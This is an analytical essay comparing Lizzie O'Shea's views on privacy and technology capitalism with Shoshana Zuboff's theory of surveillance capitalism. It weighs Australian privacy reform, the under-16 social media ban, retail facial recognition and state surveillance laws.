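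O'Shea's four general demands seem surprisingly focused on individuals, given her own theory. Deletion helps people who ask for it, and better consent rules help those who read the question before clicking. A right to sue is partly an exception, because one expensive lawsuit can change how a company treats everybody. A wider definition of personal information matters more than it sounds, since it extends every other duty in the Act. But the fair and reasonable test comes closest to her claim that privacy is not a consumer choice problem. She didn't mention the test to York, though it's hard to imagine her opposing it.

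Even that test would leave the decisions with companies, the regulator and the courts. The government received about 900 written submissions in the years before the draft, then gave the public under three weeks to comment on 54 pages of it and preferred responses of about 1,000 words. This is ordinary consultation, far short of the democratic control of technology that O'Shea wants. Individual rights also add to the regulator's work. The OAIC (2026) reported in October that demand was growing as more Australians used their privacy and information rights.

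### What businesses say

The draft keeps the small-business exemption, although the government has agreed in principle to end it. Natasha Slater of Twilio, an American company that sells messaging software to businesses, warns in Dynamic Business' *Let's talk* that bringing millions of businesses under the law overnight would "set many up to fail" and could harm competition. She thinks responsibility should follow "control and capacity", with more of it falling on the software platforms that small businesses use.

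This is a reasonable case for a slow introduction, but a weak one for a permanent exemption. A dating app with a turnover of $2 million may hold far more dangerous information than a chain of hardware shops. The Act already accounts for this to some extent by covering health providers and businesses that buy or sell personal information, whatever their turnover. Accountants, lawyers and estate agents came under it in July 2026. Slater's principle also suits O'Shea's argument quite well, since it would put the heaviest duties on the most powerful companies.

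The difficulty for the advertising industry is practical. Advertisers, exchanges and publishers share identifiers every time a page loads, and Rijo notes that each disclosure could need consent unless an exception applies. Nicholson says companies will have to review every cookie banner and marketing opt-in. Advertisers could also pay more for each new customer, as they did in the experiments on Meta when they lost outside data. These burdens are real, but one would expect them from a law meant to make tracking less attractive, and advertisers could still buy space beside relevant articles.

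A worse problem for O'Shea is that consent rules may favour the largest companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied websites just after the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018. Sites used 15% fewer outside technology companies, and the market became 17% more concentrated as Google and Facebook gained share, although both changes had faded by the end of the year. Google and Meta can ask for consent once, when a user logs in, while an unfamiliar advertising exchange has to get consent through other companies' websites. A rule limiting what a company may do with its own data avoids this problem, which is another reason to care more about the fair and reasonable test than about consent banners.

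### The under-16 ban and the duty of care

Parliament passed a social media ban for under-16s alongside the 2024 privacy amendments. Since December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. O'Shea considers this the wrong kind of intervention because it restricts children and leaves the platforms' business model unchanged.

In the interview with York, she objects partly to the process. Large news organisations, including the Murdoch press, campaigned for the ban, and Parliament passed it within days. Few politicians asked young people how they used social media. News companies have a motive to lobby for the ban because they compete with platforms for advertising, but their lobbying doesn't make the policy wrong.

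Her more substantial objections concern the ban's effects. Age checks collect sensitive information about adults as well as children, and criminals may steal it. Isolated or LGBTIQ teenagers may lose the only people they can talk to. Teenagers who stay online in breach of the rules may be less willing to ask for help, and platforms that can say they have no child users have less reason to design for children. O'Shea mentions a rise in calls to Kids Helpline, but the rise alone doesn't show that the ban caused it.

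She also cites early data suggesting that about seven in ten young people who had accounts were still on social media. Later figures from the online safety regulator, eSafety, are more mixed. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that 42.1% of 803 children aged 10 to 15 had an account on a restricted platform in March and April 2026, down about a fifth from 52.4% just before the ban. The 42.1% figure is lower than O'Shea's largely because it is a share of all children surveyed, including those who never had an account.

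In the same survey, 81.5% of the children had used one of the platforms in the previous four weeks. The law restricts accounts but doesn't stop anyone from watching videos without logging in. A child who does so may lose the settings that come with a teenager's account, and platforms can still use cookies to track them. So the ban has reduced the number of children with accounts but done little to stop use or tracking, which supports O'Shea's preference for limits on data. This support isn't conclusive, because a parent might reasonably think that fewer accounts means fewer messages from strangers, which no privacy law would achieve.

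She is more supportive of a digital duty of care, which makes platforms responsible for preventing harm to their users. She likes the idea of a flexible general duty, and wants companies to disclose what they know about risks and then act on it. She also raised the possibility of a right to sue. The government introduced its bill in October 2026 (Buza and Taha, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026), and Parliament passed it on 25 November (Children of the Digital Age, *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm*, 2026). The duty binds companies even if no user complains, which suits her collective argument. But it also brings back the problem she hoped to avoid with privacy law, because a platform told to prevent harm may remove lawful speech to be safe.

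### Artificial intelligence and faces in shops

By October 2026 O'Shea was angrier about the government's inaction. In a speech to the New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties, which Green Left reported, she said that Labor had "effectively abandoned" regulating artificial intelligence and facial recognition. In *Protecting democracy in an increasingly digital world* (2026), she wrote that privacy reform had "mostly withered on the vine" for five years, though she welcomed a recent change. She contrasted this delay with more than 100 security bills in two decades, which Parliament had an average of five days to consider.

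The charge is fair on AI-specific law, because the government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024 and then decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws. The word "abandoned" is less fair if privacy law is included, since the rule on automated decisions and the fair and reasonable test would both apply to many AI systems.

To show that voters want more, O'Shea cited a University of Melbourne and KPMG study of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, which found Australians among the least optimistic about AI. Only 30% thought its benefits outweighed its risks. O'Shea also said that 87% would be more inclined to trust and use AI products if international standards protected them. Respondents could agree with that without giving anything up, so it is better evidence that people would welcome regulation than that they would vote for it.

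She also said that less than 10% of Australians think it reasonable for a retailer to ask for biometric information, such as a face scan, before serving them. Green Left's report gives no source for this figure. She added that people experience this almost daily, which is probably an exaggeration. Also, in the best-known Australian cases, shops scanned customers without properly asking them.

Between 2018 and 2021 the hardware chain Bunnings scanned the faces of people entering more than 60 of its shops and compared them with a list of people it considered a risk. The Privacy Commissioner ruled in 2024 that this was unlawful. In February 2026 a tribunal partly disagreed, deciding that Bunnings could scan faces without consent to deal with serious crime and violence, but had not told customers enough about it. The commissioner also ruled against Kmart in 2025 for scanning shoppers' faces to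 catch refund fraud. The existing Privacy Act covers facial recognition, but leaves a lot of room to argue about when a shop may use it.

Consent is especially unhelpful here. To find one violent customer, the shop has to scan everyone who comes in, and it can't exempt people who object because it doesn't know who they are until it has scanned them. They can only stay away, which is no real choice if it is the only hardware shop in town. Somebody has to decide for all shoppers whether staff safety justifies the scanning, and a fair and reasonable test would at least address that question directly.

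## How O'Shea's position relates to Shoshana Zuboff's

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, thinks people have as little choice about surveillance in most of economic and social life as shoppers have about face scanning. Her January 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* made the phrase "surveillance capitalism" famous. Like O'Shea, she looks to law and politics for a remedy and expects little from careful consumers, but the two seem to differ on what they are fighting.

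O'Shea and Zuboff seem to have had no published exchange. In the extract from *Future Histories* on self-determination, O'Shea credits Bernard Harcourt and Jack Balkin by name but not Zuboff, and she uses "surveillance capitalism" without defining it. Her book came out only four months after Zuboff's, though Zuboff had been writing articles on the subject since 2013. So this comparison is an interpretation, and O'Shea might not accept all of it.

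The left-wing American scholars John Bellamy Foster and Robert McChesney used the phrase before Zuboff did, in a July 2014 essay called *Surveillance Capitalism*. They argued that after the Second World War American industry could produce more than people would buy. Military spending, marketing and later finance absorbed the surplus, they said, and each required new ways of watching people. By the late 1950s American companies were spending a fifth to a quarter as much on advertising as the government spent on the military, and marketers had an organised system for studying and targeting customers.

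### Zuboff's theory

Zuboff's account starts with Google's search logs. In *What Is Surveillance Capitalism?*, Zuboff (2019) explains that Google at first used these logs only to improve its search engine. If most people who typed "jaguar" wanted the car, Google could put the car first. Users supplied the data and got all the benefit through better results.

After the dot-com crash of 2001, investors pressed Google to make money, and it began using its user logs to match advertisements to users. Zuboff calls this data behavioural surplus, meaning data beyond what a company needs to improve its service. Software turns the surplus into "prediction products", estimates of what people will do now, soon or later. Companies bet on those estimates in "behavioral futures markets", much as traders bet on the future price of wheat. Google's advertising auction is the original example, although advertisers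 there pay for clicks and never see the predictions. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

Competition then pushes companies to collect more data, and more varied data, from cars, homes and voices as well as web pages. Eventually, Zuboff argues, they learn that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. Suppose a car company sells a coffee chain the prediction that certain drivers will stop for coffee this morning. Without any prompting, 20 out of 100 such drivers would stop. If the dashboard offers all 100 a discount as they approach the café, perhaps 35 will. The prediction is now more accurate because the company has changed what the drivers do. Zuboff's real examples include Pokémon Go, a mobile game whose makers charged restaurants and shops for bringing players to them.

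She calls the power to do this "instrumentarian" and contrasts it with totalitarian power. A totalitarian state uses violence and wants people to believe in its cause, whereas a surveillance capitalist doesn't care what people believe or why they act, so long as they act as predicted.

O'Shea objects that companies decide who a person is, while Zuboff objects that they don't care who a person is. Both objections can apply to the same file, as when a lender's software labels someone "short of money" purely because the label predicts clicks. But the harm O'Shea describes occurs once the company settles on the label and acts on it, whereas the main harm Zuboff describes occurs when the company steers the person's behavior. Evidence that advertising often persuades people only slightly is therefore a bigger problem for Zuboff's argument.

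Rob Lucas, in New Left Review, makes two further criticisms of the theory. He doubts that anyone can separate the surplus from the rest of the data. A search for "chest pain" can both improve Google's results and help it choose an advertisement, so "surplus" describes how data is used, not how much of it there is. He also argues that perfect prediction would undermine Google's business. If someone has $40 to spend on dinner, Google can't guarantee that customer to two restaurants at once. Its business works better when predictions are imperfect but good enough to keep several restaurants bidding.

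Neither criticism applies much to O'Shea, because she doesn't measure a surplus or say that companies seek total certainty. She is more vulnerable to Lucas's point, taken from the technology writer Evgeny Morozov, that data isn't scarce. When a company copies a record of someone's behaviour, the person hasn't lost the behaviour, so it is odd to call the copying theft. O'Shea's phrase "personal data sovereignty" has a similar problem if it means owning data like a house, but her objection to companies defining people doesn't depend on ownership.

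### What they agree on

In her New York Times article *You Are the Object of a Secret Extraction Operation*, Zuboff (2021) wrote that there is "no way to escape the machine systems that surveil us". Her 2019 article uses the example of the Nest thermostat, which belongs to Google's parent company. Two University of London researchers calculated that a buyer who joined its network of connected devices and apps would need to review nearly a thousand contracts. A customer who refuses Nest's terms may lose the updates that keep the thermostat working safely. Zuboff's example is very close to O'Shea's view that companies impose their terms on people who have no chance to negotiate.

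Zuboff wants lawmakers to outlaw the secret extraction of personal data. She points out that such a law would not threaten free expression, because it would apply regardless of what people said online. O'Shea prefers privacy law to orders to remove content for the same reason. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022), Zuboff goes further, with a programme that is hardly individualist. She argues that regulating the trade in human behaviour can't work and that democracies must abolish it and replace it with new public institutions and charters of rights.

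Both writers compare people living under surveillance capitalism to colonized peoples. Zuboff wrote in 2019 that "We are the native peoples now", whose claims to self-determination have disappeared from the map. O'Shea takes her version from Fanon and acknowledges its limits in her article *Frantz Fanon Against Facebook*.

DiBella (2019), reviewing Zuboff's book for the London School of Economics, complained that it defends the sovereign individual and has no convincing account of how people could organise. The criticism is a little unfair to Zuboff's later work, in which she puts her hopes in democratic government. But her 2021 essay is much clearer about what lawmakers should do than about how citizens could make them do it.

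Zuboff explains why organising is hard. Industrial companies needed ordinary people as workers and customers, so strikes and boycotts could hurt them. General Motors employed 735,000 people in 1965, when its market value peaked at about $225 billion. Google was worth $532 billion at the end of 2016 and had never employed more than 75,000. Most Google users neither work for the company nor pay it, so they have little to withhold from it.

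As a counterexample, DiBella cites the Google employees whose protests ended some of the company's work for the American military. A small workforce can have a lot of power if its members are hard to replace. This supports O'Shea's interest in workplace movements. Her encryption campaign also shows that she has thought harder than Zuboff about whom to recruit.

O'Shea and Zuboff disagree more clearly about giving people control of their own data. In a passage quoted by the blog From Arse to Elbow (2019), Zuboff argues against "data ownership" because even if people owned everything they had given Facebook, they would not own the predictions Facebook made from it. People who call for ownership also concede that companies may turn someone's face or emotions into data in the first place. This is a strong objection to O'Shea's enthusiasm for personal data pods, which let people decide who sees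 a record but not what a company infers from it. The blogger suggests common ownership, which Morozov also supports, and notes that it might just mean taxing companies that amass data. In her chapter on the digital commons, O'Shea also leans towards common ownership.

### Is surveillance capitalism new?

Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism "unprecedented". O'Shea distrusts the word and explains why in *Protecting democracy in an increasingly digital world* with a story from the London docks.

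In the late eighteenth century, merchants on the Thames were losing goods to dock workers, who thought they had a right to take some cargo to top up their wages. The merchants jointly funded the Marine Police Office to watch the workers and enforce the new discipline of waged labour. Its founders were John Harriott, a magistrate, Patrick Colquhoun, who collected statistics on crime, and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Colquhoun thought fear of immediate detection would prevent more theft than locks or walls. According to O'Shea, the office greatly reduced the merchants' losses at little cost. Its founders then persuaded Parliament to support it, and two years after it began the state took it over, leaving the public to pay for the merchants' police force.

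O'Shea calls the Thames River Police the first modern professional police force. That is debatable, since London already had the Bow Street Runners and Paris had a police force from the seventeenth century. Much of the evidence for the force's success comes from Colquhoun, who was trying to get the government to fund it. Still, the story is a good precedent for private surveillance that becomes a public institution without changing whom it serves.

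The merchants' surveillance of dockers is a poor precedent for Google's business. The merchants made their money from cargo and watched the dockers to protect it, and nobody sold forecasts of what a docker would do next. O'Shea doesn't need the two businesses to be alike, because she argues only that earlier generations faced many of the same questions about technology and power. They may have done so without a company like Google.

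Closer precedents suggest that the trade in personal data did not begin at Google in 2001. Current Affairs recounts that in the 1960s the Simulmatics Corporation sold advertising agencies computer models of behaviour and hoped to model all of mass culture. By 1991 the credit bureau Equifax had compiled a marketing database on 120 million Americans, including their purchase habits, to sell on CD-ROM. Lucas adds that TRW, an American company with close ties to the CIA, gathered data on tens of millions of consumers in the 1970s and sold it to lenders.

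But a CD-ROM couldn't record how people responded. A company that bought the disc could post leaflets to a list of households and wait for orders. Meta can show someone an offer, record within seconds whether they click, and adjust what it shows the next person. Zuboff accepts that advertisers have always tried to shape behaviour. She sees something new in the power to monitor and shape it automatically and continuously, well beyond advertising. In one experiment, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether this changed their emotions. The effect was tiny, but no advertising agency in the 1960s could have run such a test without its subjects noticing.

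Zuboff also worries that old comparisons lead to bad remedies. She calls this the "syndrome of the horseless carriage", after people who saw a car as a cart without its horse. The Equifax disc illustrates the problem. About 30,000 people asked for their names to be removed, and the companies cancelled the product. But removing a name from a list would do little for Amy, whose pregnancy a company inferred from other people's contacts.

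Zuboff makes a good case that the method is new, but a weaker one that companies have broken with a fairer capitalism. She thinks earlier firms' need for workers and customers created "organic reciprocities" with society, as symbolized by Henry Ford's decision to pay workers five dollars a day. Lucas calls this picture rosy, and the Marine Police's surveillance of dock workers suggests he is right.

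### Companies and the state

In O'Shea's version of the Thames story, the state takes over a surveillance system that business built. She thinks Australian governments have done something similar with two laws. The metadata retention regime, passed in 2015, makes phone and internet companies keep records for two years, including who called whom, when and from roughly where. Police and intelligence agencies can usually get these records without a warrant. The Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets agencies order technology companies to help them access encrypted messages, in some cases by building a new tool. The Act bars agencies from requiring a "systemic weakness", but critics doubt that a company can weaken security for one user without endangering others. O'Shea's work on the encryption laws won her a Human Rights Hero award in 2019, according to Green Left (2023).

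O'Shea says that both laws tried to repurpose "existing systems of surveillance capitalism" for the state. The description only partly fits. Phone companies kept call records for billing long before targeted advertising, and the retention law made them keep data for longer than their business might need. This extra data resembles Zuboff's behavioural surplus, except that the government required companies to keep it. The description fits the encryption law even less well, because that law targets messages that companies have deliberately made themselves unable to read. Signal, for example, is an encrypted messaging app run by a non-profit that sells no advertising.

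A better example is the American immigration authorities' purchase of location data that games and weather apps had collected, where the state became another customer. O'Shea's broader concern about state powers is also well founded. She reports that in July 2026 Australia's independent monitor of national security law warned of overreach and a chilling effect on political communication and the press. A month later the government proposed making several controversial powers of ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, permanent.

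Zuboff also considers the state's role. In Lucas's summary of her account, the attacks of 11 September 2001 led American officials to tolerate surveillance they might otherwise have restricted. Google and the CIA found they had common interests, and security agencies could avoid constitutional limits by leaving data collection to private companies. In her 2022 paper, she says that both democratic and authoritarian governments depend on the companies for data about whole populations. She thinks the greatest danger is that state and commercial surveillance will merge.

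Lucas objects that the state in Zuboff's book is still mostly passive. It has some bad laws and needs better ones, but businesses make the important decisions. He argues that modern states gathered information on their people from the beginning, and that the American government led the development of computing and networks. He thinks regulating companies won't be enough unless people also challenge the surveillance state. Zuboff partly answers this criticism in her 2022 paper, where she accuses democracies of "collusion". O'Shea answers it more fully by treating companies and the state as "twin powers", but she then has to ask one of them, the state, to restrain the other.

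A dispute from the pandemic shows how much this difference could matter. Several governments wanted contact-tracing apps that sent records of people's encounters to a central database. Apple and Google refused to adapt their phones' software for these apps and instead offered a system that kept most of the data on people's phones. Zuboff cites the refusal as a case of companies overruling public health authorities and elected officials. Someone who shares O'Shea's distrust of central databases might have welcomed the result but still agreed that two companies should not have had the power to decide it. Zuboff has a stronger case with Facebook's decision in February 2021 to shut down many of its Australian pages while Parliament was considering making it pay for news, because no privacy interest was at stake.

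### One kind of capitalism or all of it?

Morozov (2019), in *Capitalism's New Clothes*, criticises Zuboff for emphasising surveillance at the expense of capitalism. DiBella notes that she describes surveillance capitalism as one rogue form of capitalism that has outgrown its proper limits. He replies that companies have manipulated people for centuries through company towns and union-busting, and that service workers have had to smile as part of their jobs for decades.

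If Google charged every user $10 a month, stopped tracking them and sold no advertisements, nearly all of Zuboff's theory would no longer apply to it. Google would still decide what most people find when they search, and people who couldn't afford the fee would lose access. O'Shea would still object, because she asks who should be "the gatekeepers of our knowledge" and how to redistribute their power.

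O'Shea calls her wider target "technology capitalism" but doesn't define it carefully. In the extract on self-determination she uses the term mainly for companies that monitor people and profit from their behaviour, so it is almost a synonym for surveillance capitalism. The rest of the book is better evidence that she means something broader. Verso lists a chapter on "Exploding Cars, Racist Algorithms, and Design Beholden to the Bottom Line". The cars probably include the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Selling the Pinto didn't require monitoring drivers. O'Shea seems to remember Ford for putting profit before safety, whereas Zuboff remembers it for good wages.

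O'Shea's wider target has some advantages. Lucas doubts Zuboff's view that surveillance capitalism can be the dominant form of capitalism, because Google and Facebook earn most of their money from advertising. Advertising is a cost to the companies that buy it, so its growth depends on their profits. O'Shea's argument doesn't require the advertising business to drive the whole economy. It also covers an AI company that earns its money from subscriptions, which fits Zuboff's theory less easily.

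The disadvantage of blaming technology capitalism is that a legislature can't ban it the way it can ban the sale of location data. In practice, O'Shea also asks for laws about data. Although she blames a much larger part of the economy than Zuboff does, her demands of the Australian government, such as a right to erasure and a right to sue, are milder than Zuboff's call for abolition. This may be because O'Shea runs a campaign and needs proposals that a parliament might pass.
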